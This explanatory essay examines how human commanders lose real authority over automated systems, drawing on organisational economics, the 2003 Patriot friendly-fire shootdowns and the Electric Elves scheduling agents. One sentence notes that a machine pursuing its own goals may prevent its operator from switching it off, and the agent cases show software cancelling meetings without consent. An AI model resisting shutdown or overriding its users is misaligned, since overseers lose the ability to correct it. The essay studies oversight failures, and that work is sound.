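# How human command over AI and autonomous systems is lost, and whether it can be taken back

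## What command is, and how authority can pass to a machine

Command over automated systems means that one person or a small staff directs machines that choose many of their own actions, such as drones, air-defence batteries, trading programs and software agents. The humans set the aims and limits and answer for what happens, while the machines work out the details.

That division can shift without anyone ordering it. For example, an officer might direct a hundred drones searching a coastline. Her orders name her as commander, her screen shows every aircraft, and she can recall any of them. But software divides up the coast, sends drones towards whatever an image classifier has flagged, and prompts her to confirm each change of plan. The prompts arrive faster than she can check them, so she confirms nearly all of them. She is still formally in command, but in practice she decides very little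 of what the drones do. How does the power to decide pass from someone like her to the machines, and can she take it back once they have begun to act?

### Command, control and the loop

Military writers often treat command and control as a single term. *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces a US defence definition that describes them together as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces. Elsewhere, US doctrine separates them. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education, cites joint doctrine that defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as managing and directing forces.

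In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann objected that the official definitions were circular and proposed new ones. They defined control as all the structures and processes that a military sets up to get its work done safely: rules of engagement, standard procedures, sensors, plans, even the chain of command. They defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". On this view, a commander starts control, changes it when the situation demands and ends it. Giving orders is not enough. A platoon commander who relays a company commander's order unchanged is controlling, because he has added nothing of his own. By the same reasoning, an officer, whatever her title, is not commanding when she confirms the software's requests without reading them.

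Pigeau and McCann assumed that only humans command, because only humans think flexibly enough, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to do more than procedure requires. The point about flexible thinking is weaker now than in 2002, when software rarely produced a plan that nobody had written for it. The point about responsibility has not weakened, because responsibility does not depend on how capable the machine is. Command here therefore means setting the aims and limits of an operation and answering for the result. Control means steering the operation towards those aims by sensing, deciding and intervening.

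The terms for a person's place in control refer to the repeating cycle, or loop, of those three activities. She is in the loop if the system does not act until she consents. She is on the loop if the system acts unless she stops it, as with the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both terms describe her place in the process but not how much she knows when she has to decide.

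### What being in control requires

Much writing about humans losing control to AI never explains what they would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) proposes that someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without help, and nobody who plays fair is in control of winning a lottery, because they can't win reliably. The definition covers both terms above, since setting goals belongs to command and achieving them belongs to control.

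Control in this sense is always relative to a person and a level. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd with a dog, who moves the flock where he wants it without directing any single sheep. Likewise, the officer need not choose each drone's heading. If the search she wanted gets done and she can still change the goal, she has lost nothing that matters by leaving the headings to software. This is the best reason not to treat every machine decision as a loss of human control, but it holds only while four requirements are met.

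A commander must be able to set goals and keep resetting them. People protect their higher goals by changing lower ones. For example, a traveller who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport books a later flight to save the holiday. This ability can fail completely, as with a comatose patient or a deadlocked parliament, or partly, when someone sets goals that are unattainable or conflict with one another. Automation is highly relevant to a third kind of failure, in which a person cannot change a goal already set. An organisation that has paid a great deal for an AI system built around one goal may hesitate to change that goal, and a fully automated process running somewhere out of reach may be practically impossible to turn off. Chin and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They think this bias is especially troublesome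 for high-level strategic goals, because a bad goal can go unrecognised for a long time.

Each part of the loop can fail separately. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost the aircraft. Interpretation failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. Deciding can fail when a commander under surprise attack is paralyzed by too many options, or when he holds to a plan that new reports have made obsolete. The right intervention can also come too late. This is the obvious danger for a person supervising fast machines, since an order has no effect if it reaches a drone after the drone has acted.

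Chin and colleagues take the next element, capacity, from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. According to his law of requisite variety (1956), a system needs a wide enough range of responses to counter the disturbances it faces. They separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force had aircraft but flew them only in business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. Capacity can also be overwhelmed by numbers, as when a defence that can shoot down any one missile fails against a thousand arriving together. Human attention is limited in the same way, and a person overseeing a process too complex for her may end up doing nothing while it continues. Chin and colleagues call this failure predictable because whoever designed the job built the mismatch into it.

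Finally, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole, and with each other. Two booksellers on Amazon once used repricing programs that reacted to each other until the price of a single book passed $23 million. Each program followed the pricing rule its owner had chosen, but no one could sell the book. This kind of problem is typical of a multi-system operation, where several automated systems act at once and affect one another. Tighter rules can bring the parts into line, but they also leave a system fewer ways to respond to the unexpected, so a commander who uses them to fix misalignment may create a shortage of capacity.

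Unlike most writers on the subject, Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, while checking it still takes a lot of work, so courts could lose their ability to try cases properly even if no machine has a say in any verdict. People can also lose skills. The preprint cites research on doctors who perform endoscopies, whose detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell after continuous use of AI. The claim seems right, and it means that accident investigators cannot conclude that people were in control merely because no machine had taken over.

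Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so almost any failed plan could count as some loss of control. They also accept that the four requirements overlap. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 can be classed as a failure of capacity, because a rubber seal failed in the cold, or as a failure of alignment, because of NASA's pressure to launch often. The requirements are better suited to finding out what went wrong than to measuring how much control a person has left. They also do not settle who is deciding when the commander is not. An older piece of economics is more exact about this.

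### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the actual influence over what is decided. In companies, people with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows far more and their aims are similar enough, the superior does best to approve the subordinate's proposal.

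The model has one superior and one subordinate, who can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike at first. Both put in effort to learn what each project is worth, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither succeeds, they carry out no project. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1−E)e.

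Suppose e is 0.9. When E is also 0.9, the subordinate decides 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. When E falls to 0.2, he decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, even though the superior's right to overrule him hasn't changed.

What would push E down so far? One cause is the number of subordinates. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior with m identical subordinates, whose cost of effort depends on the total attention she pays to all of them. She chooses E so that

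(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

where B is her gain from her own favourite project, α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g′ is the cost to her of a little more attention. If e, α and B stay fixed, the left side does not change, so mE cannot change either. She has, in effect, a fixed stock of attention to spread. A stock of 1.8 gives E = 0.9 with two subordinates and E = 0.2 with nine. The table applies this to the officer and her drones, with e held at 0.9.

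| Drones under one officer | E for each drone | Officer decides | Machine decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 88.4% | 9.8% |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured an officer's attention in these units. But the direction follows from the equation.

In the same equation, the term 1 − αe is the value of checking to the superior, as a fraction of B, and it shrinks as the subordinate gets better. With α at 0.9, a rise in e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it from 0.55 to 0.19. A commander therefore has good reason to check her machines less as they improve, and she can lose real authority without any automation bias. Training her to be more sceptical would not remove this incentive. Aghion and Tirole also find that when the superior can investigate only after a proposal arrives, she is more likely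 to approve it without investigating the more urgent the decision is.

These results depend on the assumptions that each party learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and that the superior does at least as well by approving an unknown proposal as by doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the serious options would harm her, and she can verify the subordinate's information, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal is not the harmful one. Her formal authority then keeps some force even if she knows very little. This is encouraging for machine supervision, but it requires a machine that can produce evidence the commander can check in the time she has.

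Machines also differ from human subordinates in how they respond to supervision. An employee works harder when his superior interferes less, because his efforts are more likely to count. Aghion and Tirole conclude from this that a firm does best to keep its superiors somewhat overloaded, as a credible promise not to stifle initiative. That argument does not apply to a drone, whose software does not perform worse because an officer overrules it. The wide spans of control that may suit a company are therefore no precedent for one person directing a hundred machines.

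In the model, an uninformed subordinate admits that he knows nothing, because a bad project would hurt him too. Software has no such stake, so it will propose a target or a route as readily on poor information as on good, unless its designers have given it a way to hold back when it is uncertain. In the cases in the table's last column, where nothing happens, the machine could then make a proposal based on a guess, and the officer could approve it.

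A firm can use pay to bring an employee's aims closer to its own, but pay cannot correct a machine whose aims diverge because somebody specified them badly. Nor can the machine be held responsible for the outcome. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for making liability follow real authority, so that a parent company or a director with fewer activities to watch would bear more of it. A commander of many machines could use that reasoning to argue that she should bear less of the liability. If her argument were accepted, nobody would be fully responsible for the operation unless responsibility moved to whoever gave her so many machines to direct.

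Finding out who holds real authority in a given operation is difficult. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Even then, a low count is ambiguous, because an officer who never rejects a request may have examined every one and agreed, or may have examined none.

### Five points at which authority can move

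Authority can move at five points between a commander's first order and her last chance to halt a machine. The earliest is instruction, when a person gives a system an order, a rule, a setting or a goal. The machine or its designers will settle whatever the instruction leaves open, and the commander may not know that anything was open. Another is handover, when a decision or task passes from person to machine or back. A person who receives a decision at the last second has the right to make it but almost no chance of being informed, which in the model means E is close to zero.

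Supervision means watching systems already at work, and the more systems a person watches, the less attention each one gets, as the table shows. Approval means that a person in the loop consents to what a machine proposes. Her consent is a decision only to the extent that she knows what she is consenting to. A standing approval is given once for a whole class of future actions, so she has no occasion to find out what each one involves before it happens.

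The last point is whether a superior can stop an action once it has begun. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate can act without permission and the superior can reverse his decision afterwards, but only at some loss. Even if she knows he has chosen badly, she will let him carry on if she would lose more by stopping him. A person on the loop is in the same position, except that a fast machine may also finish before she knows there is anything to stop. To reassert control, she has to notice the fault in time and be able to reach every system involved. A machine that pursues goals of its own may also prevent her from switching it off.

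## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, missile launchers and computers that track and classify what the radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Soldiers were at the controls both times. In one case, the crew trusted a false label on their screen. In the other, a commander's order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

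Two soldiers in a van run the air battle for each battery, or fire unit. One identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and the other fires the missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* compared their displays to those of air traffic controllers, with icons for friend, foe and unknown moving across a digital map. A battalion command centre directs several batteries, and its tactical director can give orders to all of them.

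### What the crew can do in each mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who followed Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, divides an engagement into four steps. First, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, and the crew can add information from outside. Second, the crew use the rules of engagement to decide whether the object is hostile and a valid target. Third, the decision to fire is made. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop and must authorise the shot, whereas in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only halt it. Fourth, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

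The mode switch changes only how the decision to fire is made. In semi-automatic mode, no missile launches if the crew is distracted, whereas in automatic mode it launches anyway. Switching to automatic therefore gives advance approval to fire on every track that the software classifies as a threat. Hawley's main criticism of the design is that automatic mode is almost all-or-none, giving operators few opportunities to influence the engagement logic while it runs.

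### How automatic mode became normal

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US system against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer controlled the interception, which was reasonable when avoiding a mistaken launch might mean losing a city. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so it has far more chances to misidentify something.

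Hawley's studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s supported the view that Patriot's algorithms were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was already available and because some Cold War attacks might have required it.

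Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. These engagements were too fast and too complex for a person to approve each one, so the crews switched the system to automatic mode. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless came out of the war confident in the system and kept using automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper warning against this in 1992, but no one took it up. By his account, the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

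The Army had other warnings. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of test reports and found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The units' culture stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

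Nobody seems to have decided that software should choose Patriot's targets. Crews adopted automatic mode for use against Scuds, in a war where it appeared to work, and its use spread. Aghion and Tirole's model may explain why this seemed sensible, because in it a supervisor gains less from checking a subordinate as the subordinate's record improves. But Patriot's record came from firing at Scuds, so it was poor evidence of how well the system could tell a missile from a returning aircraft.

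### The British Tornado

In 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew challenged the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded signal and listens for a coded reply, but received none. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence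 and killed both airmen.

The inquiry listed many contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and the crew had little idea what else was in the air. The planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

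According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The longer figure may cover the whole encounter and the shorter one only the time left after classification, but neither source explains the difference. The crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

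The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not mention the mode. If they did launch it themselves, they were in the loop, but this made no difference to the result. Nearly everything they knew about the track came from the computer that had misclassified it, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire at anything with that label. The crew had formal authority over the launch, but the decision depended mostly on the software's classification.

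US Central Command, which ran the war, put more emphasis on the Tornado's IFF failure. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported its finding that this failure led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew followed the rules without negligence. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. However, over thousands of flights some transponders will fail, and an aircraft without a working one then depends on somebody doubting the system's label, which the Army had trained this crew to trust.

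### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The system could still pick out a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The table shows how the next step depended on the mode for a track that the system had classified as a threat.

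| Mode of the battery | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator halts it |

In semi-automatic mode, bringing the launchers to ready only prepares them to fire, because a person still has to approve the shot. But if the system is in automatic mode and already tracking a target it has classified as hostile, that command is the last human act before the missile launches. The standby rule put a person back in the loop, but that person now consented to a shot by giving an ordinary command about the state of the equipment.

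On 2 April 2003, the Navy pilot Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from near Karbala. In Hawley's account, his death followed from these steps:

1. The Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the Army later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
2. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to be prepared for an engagement and did not mean to start one.
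3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. Bringing a launcher to ready removed the only thing holding the system back, and the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type with its own seeker that destroys a target by hitting it. The seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft.

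The batteries carried out the tactical director's order correctly, and nobody disobeyed or misheard it. The order would have had the effect he intended if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, but he did not know which mode they were in, so he could not know what the order would do. A separate command for firing would probably have prevented the launch, as would a habit of confirming each battery's mode before changing the state of its launchers.

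Central Command's published version differs. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the command centre, which designated it a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

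Central Command may have been describing the "ready" order by its effect, but this is unclear from its summary. Hawley's account of how the launch happened deserves more weight, because his team read the boards of inquiry's documents and he explains why a battery fired on an order to prepare. His account of what the radar had detected is less certain. In 2007 he wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18, which is closer to Central Command's version than to a false track with no aircraft behind it. The remedy depends on which is true, because a better IFF system can identify a track as friendly only if there is a real aircraft behind it.

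In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, describes operators during the war seeing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and others that were really US aircraft. The batteries took reassurance from each other on 2 April, but two batteries with the same software and similar radars can make the same mistake for the same reason. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than two independent sightings would have been.

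An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought the evidence available at the time should have led him to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures but gave no details. Central Command eventually told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

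### Two errors among 41,000 flights

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is a fratricide rate of 18%, fratricide being the military term for killing one's own side. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared these engagements with the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or single flights, over about 30 days, while up to 40 US fire units and 22 from four allied nations were operating. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged.

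Measured per flight, Patriot made one fatal mistake in about 20,500. This looks like a very low error rate, but if Patriot engages all nine real missiles and also shoots at a fraction f of friendly flights, the share of its engagements that hit friends is

41,000f / (41,000f + 9)

With f at 1 in 20,500, the share is 2/11, or 18%. To bring it down to 1%, f would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000. When enemies are this rare, even a very accurate classifier will produce a worrying number of false targets among the few things it selects. Two incidents are too few to fix the true rate with any precision, but the effect of the ratio does not depend on the exact figure. (*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives a higher count, three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. It seems to include an incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one.)

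The Defense Science Board task force found it hard to pin down exact causes but identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships were too weak for them to share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended fixing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over major system actions.

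Even so, the task force judged missile defence in the war a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas assigned to it. Eight of these engagements were successes on a conservative reading and the ninth probably was, and no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. However, *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who counted 23 Iraqi launches in an Army report. She subtracted nine intercepts, one missile that blew up by itself and four that were out of range, which left nine that she said Patriot should have intercepted but did not. Her figures conflict with the official ones only if some of those nine were heading for areas that Patriot had to defend, since letting a missile fall on empty desert is not a failure.

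### The vigilance problem

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment. As Hawley recalls, he described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot concentrate for long on a display where nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what is going on, which takes up the time they have to act.

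Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call the underlying problem a catch-22. Designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, then assign a person to catch its mistakes. The operator must therefore outperform the machine on the hardest cases, with less hands-on practice than operators had before automation.

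Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The claim applies to semi-automatic mode too. A crew who cannot tell a false track from a real one will authorise firing at both, so the system fires in the same cases as it would in automatic mode, only a few seconds later.

There is good evidence that the training was inadequate. An Army board of inquiry criticised it for "rote drills", and *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) quotes the board's view that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. But the British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". These descriptions can both be true, since the crew had completed the Army's course,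 which concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The fault lay in the standard, so the crew could not have fixed it by working harder to meet it.

Hawley's team relied on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training. These methods are sound for explaining two accidents, but they cannot be used to measure how much better a well-trained crew would have done. By 2017 Hawley had become less sure of the remedy. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and he thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. US policy on weapons has long called for some form of human control, but in his experience the military treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

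### The case for automatic mode

A ballistic missile may arrive before even a well-trained crew can understand the situation and approve a shot. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that defending against a mass attack by such missiles requires a high level of automation. An operator who trusts the machine too little and insists on checking each target could be overwhelmed and lose the base he is defending. Patriot's engagements of nine missiles in 2003 support the case for automation, although the Defense Science Board noted that those missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

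The argument is strongest where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. In 2025 US forces defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian missiles, and The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched* reports that most aircraft had left the base days earlier. The Patriot crews there faced many missiles and had fewer friendly aircraft to avoid, which is closer to the conditions engineers wrote the automatic logic for than what the crews of 2003 faced.

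Using automatic mode for ballistic missiles and requiring human consent for everything else works only if the system classifies targets correctly, and in both shootdowns the classification failed. The batteries on 2 April 2003 were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but this did not protect White because the software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. It therefore makes more sense to choose the mode according to what is in the sky, and to change it when the traffic changes.

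### Taking authority back from the batteries

The Air Force already had operational control of Patriot units. After the F/A-18's loss, it barred them from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but permission would often arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The change did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

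Below that level, the Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators to query the system about how it had classified a track. A new software version and a larger coordination centre at battalion level were meant to give crews a fuller picture of the air battle. When the Army tested them in 2006, Hawley's team found that crews were completing training events without reaching the required level of performance. Simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were "all-too-frequent". These results were largely ignored in the request to release the software.

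Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that soldiers moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. In December 2024, a US warship shot down an American F/A-18 in a comparable accident involving a different weapon system. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment led to the shootdown.

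## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

A Patriot battery waits indefinitely for its operator's decision in semi-automatic mode and acts without waiting in automatic mode. Early work on adjustable autonomy, the study of when software should decide and when it should ask, mostly gave agents the same two options. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) argued that both options fail when other people or machines are waiting for the answer. They based this on their experience with office software that cancelled their own meetings.

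### The Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Ten members of a research group used it heavily from June to December 2000. Each had a personal agent, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which ran day and night. Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for research talks and order lunch. It asked for decisions through a dialog box on the user's workstation, a handheld computer or a phone. In *Electric Elves*, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (2000) also imagined similar agents helping a military organisation put together units and equipment for rapid deployment.

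Friday's hardest task was deciding whether its user would reach a meeting on time. It had to infer this from clues such as the user's location. The user usually knew the answer but did not always respond when asked, and Friday could not keep interrupting.

The first version learned from examples. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked its user what to do, and asked whether it should take such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday acted alone. Scerri and his co-authors list four failures that followed:

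- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, again after the time limit ran out.

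If a user did not answer within five minutes, the decision went back to Friday. The agent had asked because its rules called for a person's judgement, so the time limit left it to decide in the cases where it was least fit to do so, and waiting had not made it a better judge. Users kept the right to decide whether to hold their meetings, but in practice they lost it when they were away from their desks.

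### Planning a sequence of handovers

The group's answer was a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance. Some steps pass the decision to a person or back to the agent. Others allow more time for the decision by changing the arrangements with everyone else, such as by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes. The agent works through the sequence until whoever holds the decision makes it. It might ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, ask again and finally decide alone.

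Planning the whole sequence matters because each step can seem minor on its own. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times applied its learned rule each time without counting how much the delays together inconvenienced the other participants. An agent that compares whole sequences will prefer one long delay to many short ones.

Scerri and colleagues compare the sequences by calculating the expected value of each from four things: how good each party's decision would be, how likely each party is to reply by a given time, how much the team loses by waiting, and how much it loses by acting to gain more time. They estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. The table shows some of the resulting values, in arbitrary units.

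| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act alone | Ask, postpone, then act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so their exact size means little and the ranking is more informative. With one person and one agent, a late answer delays only their own work, but in a team it holds up every colleague in the meeting room, and waiting indefinitely becomes the worst choice. An agent that acts alone makes no use of the user's better knowledge. No single sequence is best in every case, however. For the large meeting in the last row, the absent user replies so slowly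 that asking adds nothing.

### How long the agent should wait

To illustrate such a rule, suppose an agent asks a person for a decision. Her reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, so her chance of replying in the next moment is the same however long the agent has already waited. Her decision is worth 10 to the team and the agent's own is worth 6, but waiting t seconds subtracts 0.02t² from either value.

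By waiting a little longer, the agent has a chance of gaining 4, the difference between the two decisions. That chance is one-tenth per second, so the expected gain is 4/10 per second. The cost of waiting rises at a rate of 0.04t per second. The agent should wait until the two are equal:

0.04t = 4/10, so t = 10 seconds

By then, the probability that the person has replied is 1 − e^(−10/10), or 63%. If her mean reply time is 20 seconds, the expected gain falls to 4/20 per second and the agent should wait only 5 seconds. The probability of a reply in that time is 1 − e^(−5/20), or 22%. The table extends the example to other reply times and compares the value of the two single handovers with that of asking and then acting.

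| Mean reply time | Agent waits | Person decides | Value if the agent acts at once | Value if it waits indefinitely | Value if it asks, then acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 20 s | 98% | 6 | 9.0 | 9.02 |
| 10 s | 10 s | 63% | 6 | 6.0 | 7.47 |
| 20 s | 5 s | 22% | 6 | −6.0 | 6.46 |
| 40 s | 2.5 s | 6% | 6 | −54.0 | 6.12 |

A slower person therefore loses most decisions to the agent even though the rule hasn't changed. She replies later, and the agent, allowing for this, gives her less time. Nobody has altered her orders or switched the system to another mode, so there is no identifiable moment when she lost authority. On these figures, the agent is also right to act this way, because the team would be worse off if it waited longer for her.

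The person may be slow only because too many agents are asking her. Scerri and colleagues note that handing a user many decisions makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely, but they model each decision separately and leave this problem to later work. If twice as many requests doubled her mean reply time from 10 seconds to 20, the share of decisions she makes would fall from 63% to 22%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with many subordinates loses real authority because she knows too little about each proposal. Here she could lose a decision because she answers too late, even if she knows exactly what to do.

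The result depends heavily on how the penalty for waiting grows. Suppose it is a steady 0.3 per second. With a mean reply time of 10 seconds, the expected gain from waiting is 0.4 per second, which always exceeds the penalty, so the agent should wait indefinitely. With a mean of 20 seconds, the gain is only 0.2, so the agent should never ask. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the penalty does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should not take it back. Whoever sets the penalty therefore also determines, perhaps without realising it, how much the person gets to decide.

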